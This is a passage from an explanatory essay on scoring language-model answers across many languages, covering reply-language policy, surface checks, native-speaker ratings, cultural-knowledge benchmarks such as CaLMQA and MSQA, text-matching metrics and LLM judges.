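Claude Opus 4.5 can write English, but when the user switched to English, it continued in the earlier language of the conversation and was as accurate as before. When the user switched from English to another language, all five models followed at least 88% of the time. Kim and colleagues conclude that the models differ in policy, not capability. That seems right, though GPT-5's accuracy fell by 6 points, more than the variation of up to 3 points that they report between runs.

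GPT-5 leads Claude Opus 4.5 by 52.5% to 49.9% when only correctness counts. Under a joint score that also required replies in English, Claude could score at most 7.7%, while GPT-5 would score at least 47.6%, even if all its wrong-language replies had been correct. Nearly all of that gap would come from which language each model tends to continue in.

A model that replies in English by policy can be as frustrating as one that can't reply in the user's language, if the user can't change the policy. When Kim and colleagues added an instruction to always reply in the language of the user's latest message, Claude's rate of English replies fell only from 7.7% to 7.1%. They also cite earlier research in which bilingual users preferred chatbots that matched their choice of language, so users who can read an English reply may still not want one.

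This objection is weaker against CaLMQA. A user who has written several messages in Spanish can evidently read Spanish, so they can at least read a Spanish reply to their English question. But a single question in Kirundi doesn't show that the person reads English, so replying in Kirundi is the only safe choice.

### Reporting more than one score

Since the joint score suits readers of one language and the ungated score suits people who can read whatever the model writes, the obvious solution is to report both. With the pass rate as well, they give the full breakdown of the answers. Suppose that 60 of the 80 failed answers in language B were correct answers in English:

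| | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Passes the surface check | 10 | 10 |
| Fails the surface check | 60 | 20 |

The joint score is 10%, the pass rate 20% and the ungated score 70%. If a share *w* of the users can also read English, the average user gets a correct and readable answer with probability

*J* + *w*(*U* − *J*).

If half of them read English, the figure is 40%. Few evaluators will have a good estimate of *w*, but anyone who knows their users can put in a number.

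The pass rate and the ungated score are not enough to determine the joint score. Tamo and colleagues report only the first two. For Qwen on MMLU, 45.2% of answers were in the right language and 51.8% were correct, which is compatible with any joint score from 0 to 45.2%. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) also defines language compliance and answer accuracy as separate measures. Its compliance measure is the share of the model's reasoning text in the right language, so even a reader with the individual results would need to choose a cut-off before calculating a joint score.

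It is better to record both the surface check result and correctness for every answer. *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation* (2026) has its human graders ignore a language mismatch when they judge correctness and record the language separately. In one example, the reviewer marked "A Midsummer Night's Dream" as correct and noted that the answer was in English. Graders can also mark an answer as unjudgeable, which is useful for gibberish. Anyone can later calculate all the scores from labels like these.

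The ungated score takes more work than the joint score because it also requires grading the answers that fail the surface check. In the 2024 version of CaLMQA, about 79% of Llama 3 70B's answers failed the check on average, so grading only the passing answers would have saved roughly four fifths of the work for that model.

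## What can be wrong with an answer that passes the surface check?

CaLMQA includes a Hindi question about the difference between India's General and OBC categories, which relate to caste and social status. Mixtral 8x22B answered with an explanation of general practitioners and gynaecologists. An answer like this passes the surface check if it is in Hindi and doesn't repeat itself, because the software never compares the answer with the question. Passing is at most a necessary condition for a good answer, so someone who knows the language and the subject has to read the passing answers to find out how many are good.

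### Native speakers rate 300 answers

Arora and colleagues did this on a small scale for the 2024 preprint, with three models and five languages (English, German, Hindi, Fijian and Kirundi). In each language, one native speaker judged the models' answers to ten culturally specific and ten culturally agnostic questions, for a total of 300 answers. The evaluators picked culturally specific questions they felt sure they could answer. The ten agnostic questions were the same in every language, and the researchers supplied bullet-point answers to them in English.

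For each question, the evaluator saw the three answers in random order and noted whether each was in the right language, how serious its factual errors were and whether it left out anything important. They then rated each answer on a five-point scale from "unusable" to "excellent" and ranked the three. Each question took 20 to 40 minutes, and the whole exercise cost about $720.

Each model gave 100 answers, so the percentages below are also counts. The columns for factual issues and omissions add up the preprint's counts across languages and include minor problems. Average length covers all of a model's CaLMQA answers that were in the right language and free of repetition.

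| Model | Top rating | Lowest rating | Factual issues | Omissions | Average length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 59% | 5% | 32% | 25% | 469 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 43% | 8% | 30% | 39% | 302 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 15% | 38% | 50% | 78% | 255 |

GPT-4 Turbo got the best ratings, although Claude 3 Opus had a slightly better surface score (95.2% against 93.1%). The surface scores cover 19 languages and the ratings only five, so the two rankings aren't strictly comparable. But in German, Hindi, Fijian and English, the evaluators judged 159 of the two models' 160 answers to be fully in the right language, so a check for the right language could hardly have distinguished the models there.

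The number of factual issues doesn't distinguish Claude from GPT-4 Turbo either. More of Claude's were major (15 against 7), but 19 of the 22 major errors across both models were in Kirundi. The models differ most clearly in omissions. GPT-4 Turbo's answers were more than 50% longer than Claude's, so they had more room to cover everything. Raters may also like longer answers regardless of what they cover, and this evaluation can't separate the two effects.

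### How well omissions and errors predict a rating

Arora and colleagues measured how well several features of an answer predict its rating. They fitted a separate statistical model for each feature and reported each feature's marginal R-squared, which is the share of the variation in ratings that the feature accounts for, without counting differences in how generous the evaluators are. It ranges from 0, when the feature doesn't help predict the rating, to 1, when the feature completely determines it.

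| Feature | Marginal R-squared |
|---|---|
| Omissions | 0.740 |
| Factual issues | 0.560 |
| Right language | 0.327 |
| Which model wrote the answer | 0.189 |
| Culturally specific or agnostic question | 0.061 |

The values add up to more than 1 because the features overlap. An answer with major factual errors usually also leaves out the right information, so the same low rating counts toward both values. The same person judged the omissions and gave the overall rating a few minutes later, which probably makes the link between the two look stronger than it would with separate judges.

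Another reason for the high value for omissions is that refusals count as omissions. In Fijian, 15 of Mixtral's 20 answers were not in Fijian, and the evaluator marked 17 of the 20 as having major omissions but none as having major factual errors. An apology in English leaves out the requested information without stating anything false. The calculation includes these answers even though they would have failed the surface check, so we can't tell from the figures how well omissions predict ratings among answers that pass. I expect omissions to remain important, given the comparison between GPT-4 Turbo and Claude, but the value could well be lower than 0.740.

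### Worse answers to culturally specific questions

In the preprint's statistical model, the odds of reaching any given rating or better were about 2.07 times as high for answers to agnostic questions as for answers to culturally specific ones (an estimated log-odds difference of 0.726, and e^0.726 ≈ 2.07). So if half of the specific answers reach a certain rating, 67% of the agnostic ones do (2.07/3.07). According to the preprint, 67% is the chance that an agnostic answer is rated higher than a specific one, but under the same model that chance is about 62% for a randomly chosen pair.

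The table below shows where GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus made factual errors. Each row reflects one person's judgement, so Arora and colleagues make no claims about individual languages.

| Language | Fully in the right language (of 40) | Factual issues, specific (of 20) | Factual issues, agnostic (of 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | 40 | 4 | 0 |
| Hindi | 39 | 6 | 0 |
| English | 40 | 2 | 2 |
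| Fijian | 40 | 5 | 9 |
| Kirundi | 2 | 20 | 14 |

German and Hindi fit the overall pattern well. All the wrong dates, names and events that evaluators commented on were in answers to specific questions, such as a claim that the Indian stock index Nifty was launched in 1995 instead of 1996. Fijian shows the opposite pattern, perhaps because the Fijian evaluator sometimes recorded misspelt or unclear words as factual issues.

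The results were by far the worst in Kirundi, where neither model gave a culturally specific answer without a factual issue. One answer from Claude was in Kinyarwanda and described Rwanda, and GPT-4 Turbo described the king Ntare Rugamba as a man who agreed to die in the king's place. Most of these answers were only partly in Kirundi, so a good surface check might have caught them, but the preprint's check excluded Kirundi.

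The evidence for the overall difference is weaker than its p-value (below 0.001) suggests. There were only ten different agnostic questions, and the statistical model doesn't account for differences in their difficulty. If those ten happened to be easy, the models would look better on agnostic questions in all five languages. Evaluators may also have found more mistakes in the specific answers because they had chosen subjects they knew well. Of the three models, only Claude showed a statistically significant drop individually, and its share of top ratings fell from 56% on agnostic questions to 32% on specific ones.

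In the 2025 version of CaLMQA, Arora and colleagues used a much larger question set and the stricter definition, and again found more factual errors in answers to culturally specific questions.

### Good Thai, wrong custom

A user who asks in Thai about local mourning customs and gets an answer in good Thai may reasonably assume that the model knows Thailand. In *MSQA*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) call this assumption the "Illusion of Cultural Alignment". Their benchmark, published in July 2026, has 1,064 questions in 11 language groups. Native speakers wrote the questions from local sources, and each question has one short answer that doesn't change over time. The researchers asked 21 models every question five times and used Gemini 3.1 Pro to compare the replies with the reference answers.

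The main score, F, is the harmonic mean of two percentages: the share of all questions answered correctly, and the share answered correctly among those that the model attempted. It therefore penalises both wrong answers and frequent refusals to commit. These are the results for some of the models:

| Model | Correct | No clear answer | Wrong | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.9% | 2.6% | 29.6% | 68.7 |
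| GPT-5.5 | 55.1% | 1.7% | 43.2% | 55.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 48.1% | 17.8% | 34.1% | 52.8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50.4% | 1.6% | 48.0% | 50.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 39.5% | 38.8% | 21.7% | 49.0 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 24.9% | 9.8% | 65.3% | 26.2 |

Claude Opus 4.7 gave the fewest wrong answers of all 21 models, but it ranks seventh on F because it so often gave no definite answer. This may also explain why it scored 68.9 in French but only 11.3 in Chinese and 16.9 in Thai. Its predecessor scored 43.9 in Chinese and 51.0 in Thai, and it seems unlikely that the newer model lost most of that knowledge. For a reader who can't check the facts, "I'm not sure" is much better than a confident mistake.

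Confident mistakes were common. Chen and colleagues asked the models to state their confidence, and most models were right only 20 to 50% of the time when they stated confidence above 90%. They describe GPT-5.2 as reasonably calibrated, but its stated confidence was still off by 34 percentage points on average. Fluency and stated confidence therefore do little to help a reader spot a wrong answer.

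The scores show large gaps in knowledge, but they don't measure the illusion, because MSQA doesn't score fluency and has no culturally agnostic questions for comparison. Its questions are also hard by design. Reviewers could revise or replace a question if trial models answered it correctly too often, so a score of 50% doesn't mean that a model knows half of what a local person knows. GPT-5.5 scored lower in English (58.8) than in French, Russian, Korean and Portuguese. The mix of difficulty differs by language, so these scores are more useful for comparing models than for comparing languages.

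(Gemini 3.1 Pro is both the judge and the winner, which is awkward. Matching an answer to a reference leaves less room for favouritism than judging quality does, but the researchers themselves list this as a limitation.)

A control experiment better supports the claim that the models lack the necessary knowledge. Translating the questions into English raised the score only from 21.1 to 25.5. If the models had known the answers and just struggled with the languages, translation should have helped much more. Adding web search to the original questions gave a similar score, 25.9.

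None of the 11 language groups is low-resource by CaLMQA's rule. Leading models write well in all of them, so answers like these would mostly pass a surface check.

### Grammar mistakes in the right language

In Finnish, the vowels of an ending have to match those of the word it attaches to, so "in the house" is *talossa*, not *talossä*. A language identification program would still label a sentence containing *talossä* as Finnish, since nearly all of the sentence's letter sequences are Finnish.

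*M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026) tests whether models notice such errors in 30 languages, from English to Fijian and Dzongkha. The three researchers work at RWS TrainAI, part of a company that sells language services. Professional linguists wrote correct and incorrect sentences that depend on rules English doesn't have, then selected the hardest. The model decides whether each sentence is grammatical.

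The score is the Matthews correlation coefficient. If *TP* is the number of wrong sentences that the model flags, *FN* the number of wrong sentences it accepts, *FP* the number of correct sentences it flags and *TN* the number of correct sentences it accepts, then:

MCC = (*TP* × *TN* − *FP* × *FN*) / √((*TP* + *FP*)(*TP* + *FN*)(*TN* + *FP*)(*TN* + *FN*))

Perfect judgement scores 1, and random guessing scores about 0. The best of more than 50 models reached only 0.36. With 100 wrong and 100 correct sentences, a model would get this score by flagging 50 of the wrong ones and 16 of the correct ones. As in this example, most of the models' mistakes were wrong sentences that they failed to flag.

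Burkert and colleagues contrast this with the fluent text that the same models produce, and say that some of the errors are ones "a child would catch". But proofreading differs from writing. A model could miss *talossä* in someone else's sentence and never make that mistake in its own writing, because *talossa* is far more common in its training data. The linguists also chose sentences that were difficult for the leading models, which partly explains the scores close to chance. M-GATE is good evidence that models are unreliable proofreaders, which matters if an evaluator wants to use one to grade answers, but it doesn't measure how many grammar mistakes they make in their own answers.

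CaLMQA provides little direct evidence of errors that pass the surface check. Evaluators commented on 12 spelling or grammar problems. Nine were in GPT-4 Turbo's answers, and eight of those nine were in Fijian. The answers were otherwise mostly good, and all of GPT-4 Turbo's Fijian answers counted as in the right language. So a model can write a useful answer in a low-resource language and still make mistakes that the surface check misses.

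M-GATE's other main task is closer to writing. The model translates English text into another language and back, and a panel of language models looks for changes in meaning. Quality correlated strongly (0.86) with the logarithm of a language's share of Common Crawl, a large public collection of web pages. English makes up 41% of it and Fijian about 0.0001%. Burkert and colleagues say the penalty for low-resource languages is shrinking in newer models.

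### True but incomplete, or simply false

Questions on school subjects make it easier to separate a lack of facts from a lack of local knowledge, since photosynthesis works the same way everywhere. In *Facts Do Care About Your Language*, Berman, Kansal and Liu (2025) put 54 secondary-school questions to two sizes of Llama 3.1 and told the models to answer in the language of the question. For each question they listed the words that a good answer needs, such as "sunlight", "carbon dioxide" and "glucose" for photosynthesis. They used Google Translate to turn the answers into English. Bilingual evaluators then counted the listed words in each answer and scored it for false information on a scale of 1 to 3 and for unnecessary information on a scale of 1 to 5, with 1 the best score on both.

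| Language | Model | Required words present | False information (1–3) | Unnecessary information (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 8B | 94.4% | 1.04 | 1.35 |
| English | 70B | 97.5% | 1.09 | 1.26 |
| Farsi | 70B | 87.4% | 1.06 | 1.13 |
| Hindi | 8B | 51.2% | 1.50 | 2.13 |
| Hindi | 70B | 77.3% | 1.13 | 1.30 |
| Hebrew | 8B | 27.3% | 1.93 | 3.48 |
| Hebrew | 70B | 69.3% | 1.44 | 2.11 |

Berman and colleagues conclude that the models are less factual in languages with fewer speakers. For the larger model, this is clearly true only of Hebrew. Its Farsi answers contained no more false information than its English ones, and its Hindi answers hardly more, but both left out more of the required words. This resembles the CaLMQA ratings, where omissions mattered at least as much as errors. Translation may account for some of the missing words, since a correct Hindi term could be translated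 as a different English word.

The number of speakers also doesn't predict the order very well. Farsi has about a third as many speakers as Hindi but did better. It's unclear how many of the smaller model's Hebrew answers would have passed a surface check.

Researchers often call a fluent, plausible answer that is false or made up a hallucination. In *So, How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate on Low-Resource Languages?*, Trivedi, Shaikh and Sharma (2026) looked for hallucinations in Burmese and Armenian answers from Gemini 2.5, two sizes of Llama 3.1 and two models built for those languages. They used software to measure how similar an answer's meaning is to the reference and whether one follows from the other, and they added human checks. The human checks matter because similarity alone is a poor guide to truth. For example, "Nifty was launched in 1995" and "Nifty was launched in 1996" are nearly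 the same by most similarity measures, though only one is true.

### Do surface scores still separate models?

In languages where nearly every answer passes, surface scores are little help in telling which model is better. An evaluator would need about 2,300 answers from each model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between a 99% and a 98% pass rate at the usual 5% significance level. The 2024 version of CaLMQA has at most 102 culturally specific questions in any language. The 2025 version may have enough questions in some languages, but a one-point difference in pass rate would matter much less to users there than the differences in omissions and factual errors.

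When two good models have different averages over many languages, a few languages may produce the whole difference. In 2024, Claude 3 Opus led GPT-4 Turbo by an average of 2.17 points over 19 languages. A gap of 41 points in a single language could cause this. The preprint describes both models as having almost no issues in most languages, so the lead probably comes from a few difficult ones such as Afar.

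The check is most informative in languages that some models can write and others can't. Fijian was one of these in 2024. All 40 answers from Claude and GPT-4 Turbo were in Fijian, compared with five of Mixtral's 20. In German all three models were close to the maximum. In Kirundi they were all close to zero, with only three of 60 answers fully in the language, so a strict pass-or-fail check would have shown that the models were bad but not which was worst.

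The languages in this middle range change as models improve. The 2025 version of CaLMQA reports surface errors in low-resource languages, so the check had not become redundant for them by then. For German or Spanish, the check is now more useful as a way to catch an update that makes a model start answering in English again.

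## How can correctness be scored in many languages?

Someone who reads Kirundi and knows Burundian history can judge an answer about King Ntare by reading it, but few evaluators can pay for such people in every language. The cheaper methods all have gaps:

| Method | What it needs | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Text matching | A reference answer | Inflected, reworded and long answers |
| LLM judge | A model that knows the language and usually the subject | Languages and cultures the judge knows poorly |
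| Translation into English before checking | A good translator for the language | Lost nuance, and languages with no translator |
| Native graders | People who know the language and the subject | Cost, scarcity and disagreement |
| Proxy tasks | A related task that software can score | Anything the related task doesn't require |

### Text matching

Exact match gives an answer 1 if it is identical to a reference answer and 0 otherwise, usually after software has removed capitals and punctuation. Token F1 gives partial credit for shared words. (A token here is normally a whole word, not one of the fragments that models work with.) It is the harmonic mean of two shares:

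precision = shared words / words in the answer

recall = shared words / words in the reference

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose the question is where somebody was born and the reference answer is "Helsinki". The English answer "in Helsinki" fails exact match, but its precision is 1/2 and its recall is 1, so its F1 is 0.67. In Finnish, "in Helsinki" is a single word, *Helsingissä*, which doesn't match *Helsinki*, so the answer scores zero on both exact match and F1.

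Finnish nouns have about 15 cases, so listing every acceptable form is tedious, and many languages have no software that reduces words to their basic form. Another option is to compare short sequences of characters, as the chrF measure does. In a simplified version using only letter pairs, *Helsinki* has seven pairs and *Helsingissä* ("in Helsinki") has ten. They share five, which gives an F1 of 0.59. But *Helsingborg*, a city in Sweden, also has ten pairs and shares the same five with *Helsinki*, so the wrong city gets the same score.

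Korean attaches endings to nouns too. Roh and colleagues used exact match in XLQA, so part of the gap they found between English and the other languages may come from the scoring.

ROUGE is a family of measures for longer texts such as summaries. ROUGE-1 counts shared words and ROUGE-2 counts shared pairs of neighbouring words. ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, even with other words in between, and computes an F1 from its length. If the reference is "Nifty was launched in 1996", the false answer "Nifty was launched in 1995" shares four of its five words with the reference and gets a ROUGE-L score of 0.8, while the correct answer "The index began in 1996" shares two and scores 0.4.

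This problem is worse for long answers, because a long explanation can be written well in many ways. Arora and colleagues cite several studies in which neither ROUGE nor BERTScore, which uses a language model to compare words by meaning, correlated well with human judgements of long answers. Those studies were mostly in English, the language in which the scoring software works best.

### How an LLM judge works

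An LLM judge is a language model that grades another model's answers. The usual procedure is:

1. The evaluator writes instructions that define the criteria and the scale.
2. Software inserts the question and the answer, sometimes with a reference answer, and sends everything to the judge.
3. The judge returns a score, often with a short explanation.
4. Software extracts the scores and averages them.
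5. People grade a sample of the same answers, and the evaluator measures how well the judge agrees with them.

(Some judges compare two answers and pick the better one instead. The order of the answers can affect the choice, so careful evaluators run each comparison both ways round.)

*Task-Preserving Multilingual Instruction Tuning for Open-Ended QA in WMT 2026 MIST* (2026) includes a typical prompt for Google's Gemma-4. The model must give a score from 1 to 3 with a short explanation, and the prompt puts explicit requests first, such as the language, format and length of the answer. Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025) used a more detailed set-up in *Findings of the WMT25 Multilingual Instruction Shared Task*. Their judges received the same instructions as the human graders and scored each open-ended answer from 1 to 7 for instruction following, naturalness and coherence, with a separate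 run for each criterion.

The Gemma-4 prompt has the judge use only the question and the answer. Without a reference answer, the judge has to supply the facts itself, and a model that lacks the information about why the king was called Ntare can't distinguish a real explanation from an invented one. A reference answer turns the task into a comparison of two texts, which is much easier. But the 2024 version of CaLMQA has no reference answers for most of its low-resource languages.

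### Agreement with people in 18 languages

Kreutzer and colleagues tested four judges on users' votes from Chatbot Arena. They took 200 pairs of replies in each of 18 languages other than English and measured how well each judge's preferences matched the users', using Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − *D*ₒ/*D*ₑ

*D*ₒ is the disagreement between the judge and the users, and *D*ₑ is the disagreement expected if all the ratings were shuffled at random. Alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for agreement no better than chance.

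| Judge | Alpha | Languages in which it was the best judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.28 | 6 |
| Command A | 0.26 | 6 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.25 | 5 |
| Aya Expanse 32B | 0.20 | 1 |

These values are low. If there were no ties and each side won half the time, *D*ₑ would be 50%, so an alpha of 0.28 would mean that the judge disagreed with users 36% of the time and agreed 64% of the time, compared with 50% agreement for a coin toss.

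Some of the disagreement comes from the users. Between 27% and 43% of the 2024 votes in each language were ties, and people who find two replies about equally good may choose almost at random. If users picked the better reply only 75% of the time, a judge that always picked it would agree with 75% of the votes and have an alpha of 0.5. So alpha understates how good the judges are, though it's hard to say by how much without knowing how often two users would agree.

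Kreutzer and colleagues conclude that the best judge depends on the language. This may be true, but their results are weak evidence for it. With 200 pairs, an agreement rate near 64% has a standard error of over 3 percentage points, while the top three judges differ by about 1.5 points. Three equally good judges could easily have ranked first in 6, 6 and 5 languages by chance.

Another way to test a judge is to give it the same material in several languages and see whether its verdict changes. Fu and Liu (2025), in *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?*, did this in 25 languages. They treated each language version as a separate grader and measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is similar to alpha. GPT-4o was the most consistent, but its kappa reached only 0.54 for yes-or-no verdicts and 0.32 for grades. Aya Expanse, trained specifically for multilingual use, was no more reliable.

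Consistency also doesn't guarantee accuracy, because a judge can make the same mistake in every language. In *When Languages Disagree* (2026), a judge was more accurate but less consistent on story endings (74% correct, kappa 0.24) than on exam questions (56% correct, kappa 0.55). This comparison is rough because the two datasets differ in difficulty.

### Judges in low-resource languages

Researchers often use language-model judges in languages where nobody has tested them. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (2026) reviews 33 papers from a large archive of language-technology research. In 23 of them, the researchers compared the judge with human or other trusted labels in at least one language, but they did not always check the languages they used the judge for. One group built a judge for five languages and compared it with human judgments only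 in English. The 33 papers covered only three languages of sub-Saharan Africa (Maasai, Swahili and Yoruba) and no Pacific Island languages, so the survey found no evidence on judges in Fijian, Samoan or Tongan.

Model judges do fairly well when the texts they are given contain all the information needed for scoring. For *WAXAL* (2026), a collection of African speech recordings, Gemini 3.1 Pro rated how well automatic transcripts preserved the meaning of a reference text. Its scores correlated with those of native speakers at 0.74 in Akan and 0.68 in Amharic, and were barely higher on average. With only about 50 pairs per language, the true correlations could plausibly be anywhere from 0.5 to 0.85.

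Judges can also assign simple labels fairly well in most languages. In *To Lie or Not to Lie?* (2026), three judges decided whether a model had gone along with a request for misinformation or refused. They typically agreed with people more than 85% of the time, but agreement was lower and more variable in Igbo, a Nigerian language with about 30 million speakers.

The most detailed test of factual judgement is also in Igbo. Uzor, Lemofouet and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?*, asked models to explain Igbo proverbs, rituals and customs in a few sentences. Gemini 2.0 Flash and a native-speaking linguist scored the same 1,238 answers from 0 to 2 on several criteria. They gave the same score for language quality 91% of the time (weighted kappa 0.83), but the kappa for cultural accuracy was only 0.11. Gemini's average score for cultural accuracy was 0.57, while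 the linguist's was 0.05.

The judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, seems to have had little of the knowledge it needed. When it answered the questions itself, the linguist rated only 26% of its answers fully correct. Translating everything into English probably wouldn't have helped, because most of the models were about as inaccurate when asked in English.

The 0.11 is open to some doubt because only one person graded the answers, and a second linguist might have been more generous. Kappa can also be low when nearly every human score is zero, even if a judge makes few mistakes. But the tenfold difference in average scores is too large for the choice of statistic to explain.

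Much of the good result for language quality (0.83) could come from telling gibberish from fluent text, which is easy. A third of the prompts were entirely in English, and two of the seven models often broke down or repeated themselves when asked in Igbo.

In Bashkir, a Turkic language of Russia, judges were much worse at scoring language. *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of Large Language Models to a Low-Resource Agglutinative Language* (Arabov and Khaybullina, 2026) reports correlations with native speakers' scores of 0.46 for grammar, 0.33 for coherence and 0.16 for correctness of the language (not statistically significant). The judges also used a narrower range of scores than the speakers and ranked some models in a different order.

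Model judges can also err in either direction. The Igbo judge was too generous, but in *AFRILANGTUTOR* (2026), a study of language-teaching answers, native speakers of ten African languages mostly gave higher scores than GPT-5.2 did. The two sets of scores differed more in Yoruba and Zulu than in most of the other languages.

Such differences can distort comparisons between languages. Suppose a judge accepts 90% of correct answers in every language, but accepts 10% of wrong answers in English and 40% in Kirundi. A model that is right 40% of the time in both would score 42% in English (0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.6) and 60% in Kirundi (0.9 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6), only because the judge accepts more wrong answers in Kirundi. Comparisons between models within one language are safer because the judge is lenient to all of them, although it may still favour longer answers or text from its own model family.

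### Translating answers before checking them

Fact-checking software and judges work best in English, so an evaluator can translate the answers into English first. Gupta, Mehta and colleagues (2025) tested this approach in 30 languages in *Found in Translation*. They asked models 150 factual questions in each language and translated the answers with Meta's NLLB. Another language model then split each translated answer into separate claims and checked how many the original model's English answer supported. It also checked the claims in the English answer against the translation, because otherwise a short, vague answer would score too well. For example, Llama 3 8B explained Mendel's laws of inheritance in 365 words in English, but its Hindi answer came to 85 words in translation and left out much of the content.

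The final score is the harmonic mean of the two shares. GPT-4o averaged 0.68 and Llama 3.1 8B averaged 0.32. To see how much the translation itself contributed, Gupta and colleagues translated English answers into ten languages and back, then compared them with the originals. Scores ranged from 0.86 in Japanese and Tamil to 0.94 in Russian and Spanish. Native speakers also rated how well the translations into English preserved the information, and the average was 4.26 out of 5. Translation therefore costs something, but it can't explain most of the gap between 0.32 and 1. (A perfect score isn't a realistic target, though. If a model answered twice in English, it probably wouldn't make exactly the same claims both times.)

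The method measures consistency with the English answer rather than correctness. This is reasonable for Mendel's laws, which models usually know most about in English. For King Ntare, the English answer might be wrong, and a correct answer in Kirundi would then lose points for contradicting it. If a trustworthy source exists, an evaluator can avoid this by checking the translated claims against that source instead.

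Translation can also remove the errors an evaluator wants to find. A translator may turn clumsy or ungrammatical Kirundi into smooth English, so the method is a poor measure of how well a model writes. Translation can lose tone too. In *Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), a judge treated the Swahili *ni utoto tu* ("it is just childishness") as similar in meaning to the English "they're still learning". A native speaker disagreed, because *utoto* is harsher. The judge agreed with that speaker on 95% of items overall, so such errors may be rare in Swahili, one of the better-supported African languages.

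All ten languages in the translation checks are well supported, so the results don't show how much would be lost in translation for Wolof or Afar. Google Translate covers 249 languages and NLLB covers 204, out of roughly 7,000 in the world. The method can't be used for the rest, as Gupta and colleagues acknowledge.

### Native graders

Using native speakers who know the subject as graders avoids most of these problems. Arora and colleagues paid about $2.40 for each CaLMQA answer their evaluators rated. At that rate, grading one model's answers to all 51,700 questions in the 2025 version would cost about $124,000, with only one evaluator per answer.

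Besides costing money, human grading requires people who can be hard to find. For some of the low-resource languages in the 2024 version, Arora and colleagues could find only one person to write questions, and a good grader must know the answers as well as the language. Even in larger languages, human grades are often missing. Kocmi and colleagues' open-ended test covers 20 languages, but they had human grades for checking the judges in only ten.

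Graders also disagree with each other, especially about style or a dialect they don't speak. Measuring this disagreement requires more than one grader.

A sensible compromise is to let a judge grade everything and have native speakers grade a random sample in each language. If a share *s* of the correct answers and a share *f* of the wrong answers in the sample pass the judge, and the judge accepts a share *q* of all the answers, then an estimate of the true score is

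(*q* − *f*)/(*s* − *f*).

In the Kirundi example above, this gives (0.6 − 0.4)/(0.9 − 0.4), or 40%, which is correct. But when *s* and *f* are close, small errors in either have a large effect on the result. For a judge as poor as the one in the Igbo study, using the human grades alone would be simpler.

### Two copies of a model in conversation

Song, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *MuG-Eval*, avoid grading text altogether. Two copies of the same model have to exchange information in the target language, and software checks whether they completed a task. There are three tasks:

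- **Twenty questions:** One copy receives a secret word. The other has a list of 100 candidates and can ask up to 20 yes-or-no questions in the target language.
- **Passage:** One copy sees a passage from the reading test Belebele, and the other sees the question and four possible answers. The second copy can ask up to ten yes-or-no questions before it chooses.
- **Code:** One copy describes a short computer program in the target language. The other has to rebuild the program from the description, and the result must pass a set of automatic tests.

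In the first two tasks, the replies are "yes", "no" or "maybe" in English, so the model has to write only the questions in the target language. GlotLID, a language identification tool, checks that the questions are in that language. In the code task, a description fails if it copies more than 20 consecutive characters from the program.

Song and colleagues tested eight models in 30 languages, ten in each resource group. Their low-resource group includes Igbo, Yoruba, Swahili and Telugu. These are some of the success rates (the high-resource group includes English):

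| Task | Model | English | High | Mid | Low |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twenty questions | GPT-4o | 75.7% | 72.6% | 69.2% | 44.8% |
| Twenty questions | Qwen2.5-72B | 72.1% | 53.9% | 40.6% | 11.0% |
| Passage | GPT-4o | 85.6% | 77.3% | 74.3% | 58.8% |
| Passage | Qwen2.5-72B | 80.3% | 76.6% | 72.4% | 36.6% |
| Code | GPT-4o | 88.4% | 89.0% | 86.6% | 74.7% |
| Code | Qwen2.5-72B | 84.8% | 87.6% | 84.2% | 49.3% |
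| Code | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90.9% | 74.6% | 84.4% | 72.1% |

MuG-Eval's three tasks all correlate at more than 0.75 with Belebele, Global-MMLU and MULTIQ, the set of easy questions that Holtermann and colleagues used. These correlations probably pool all the models and languages, and if so, they are weaker evidence for MuG-Eval than they seem. On almost any test, large models outscore small ones and models do better in French than in Igbo, so almost any two tests would correlate. It would be more useful to know whether MuG-Eval ranks similar models correctly within a single language.

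Some failures also have nothing to do with how well a model knows the language. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 10 points lower on the code task in high-resource languages than in mid-resource ones, but it is unlikely to write Lithuanian better than Spanish. It may have broken one of the task's rules more often in some languages. In the twenty questions game, Google Translate supplied the words in each language, so a bad translation could make the game harder.

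The larger gap is that both players are the same model, so they may understand each other's odd phrasing when a native speaker would not. The games also don't require local knowledge or full answers to people's questions. A model could play all three well in Kirundi without knowing of King Ntare.

### Translation quality as a stand-in

Translation is a practical test because reference translations already exist in about 200 languages. In *Translation as a Scalable Proxy for Multilingual Evaluation*, Issaka, Rosas Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) asked whether a model that translates well into a language also does well on other tests in that language. Fourteen open-weight models, with 1 to 72 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), translated English sentences into other languages. The researchers scored the translations with seven automatic measures and correlated these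 scores with the models' scores on nine benchmarks.

Their main results are median correlations of 0.91, 0.89 and 0.87 for three measures that use trained models to score translations. These figures come from one model, Microsoft's Phi-4, which they chose as a representative case, but they found the same general pattern across model sizes. BLEU, an older measure that counts shared word sequences, had a median correlation of 0.79, so the link doesn't depend entirely on the newer measures.

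The median correlation was 0.87 for HellaSwag, a test of common sense, and 0.83 for Belebele, but 0.72 for the mathematics problems in MGSM and 0.62 for INCLUDE, which tests knowledge in its regional context. A correlation of 0.62 means that translation quality accounts for about 38% of the variation between languages (0.62² ≈ 0.38).

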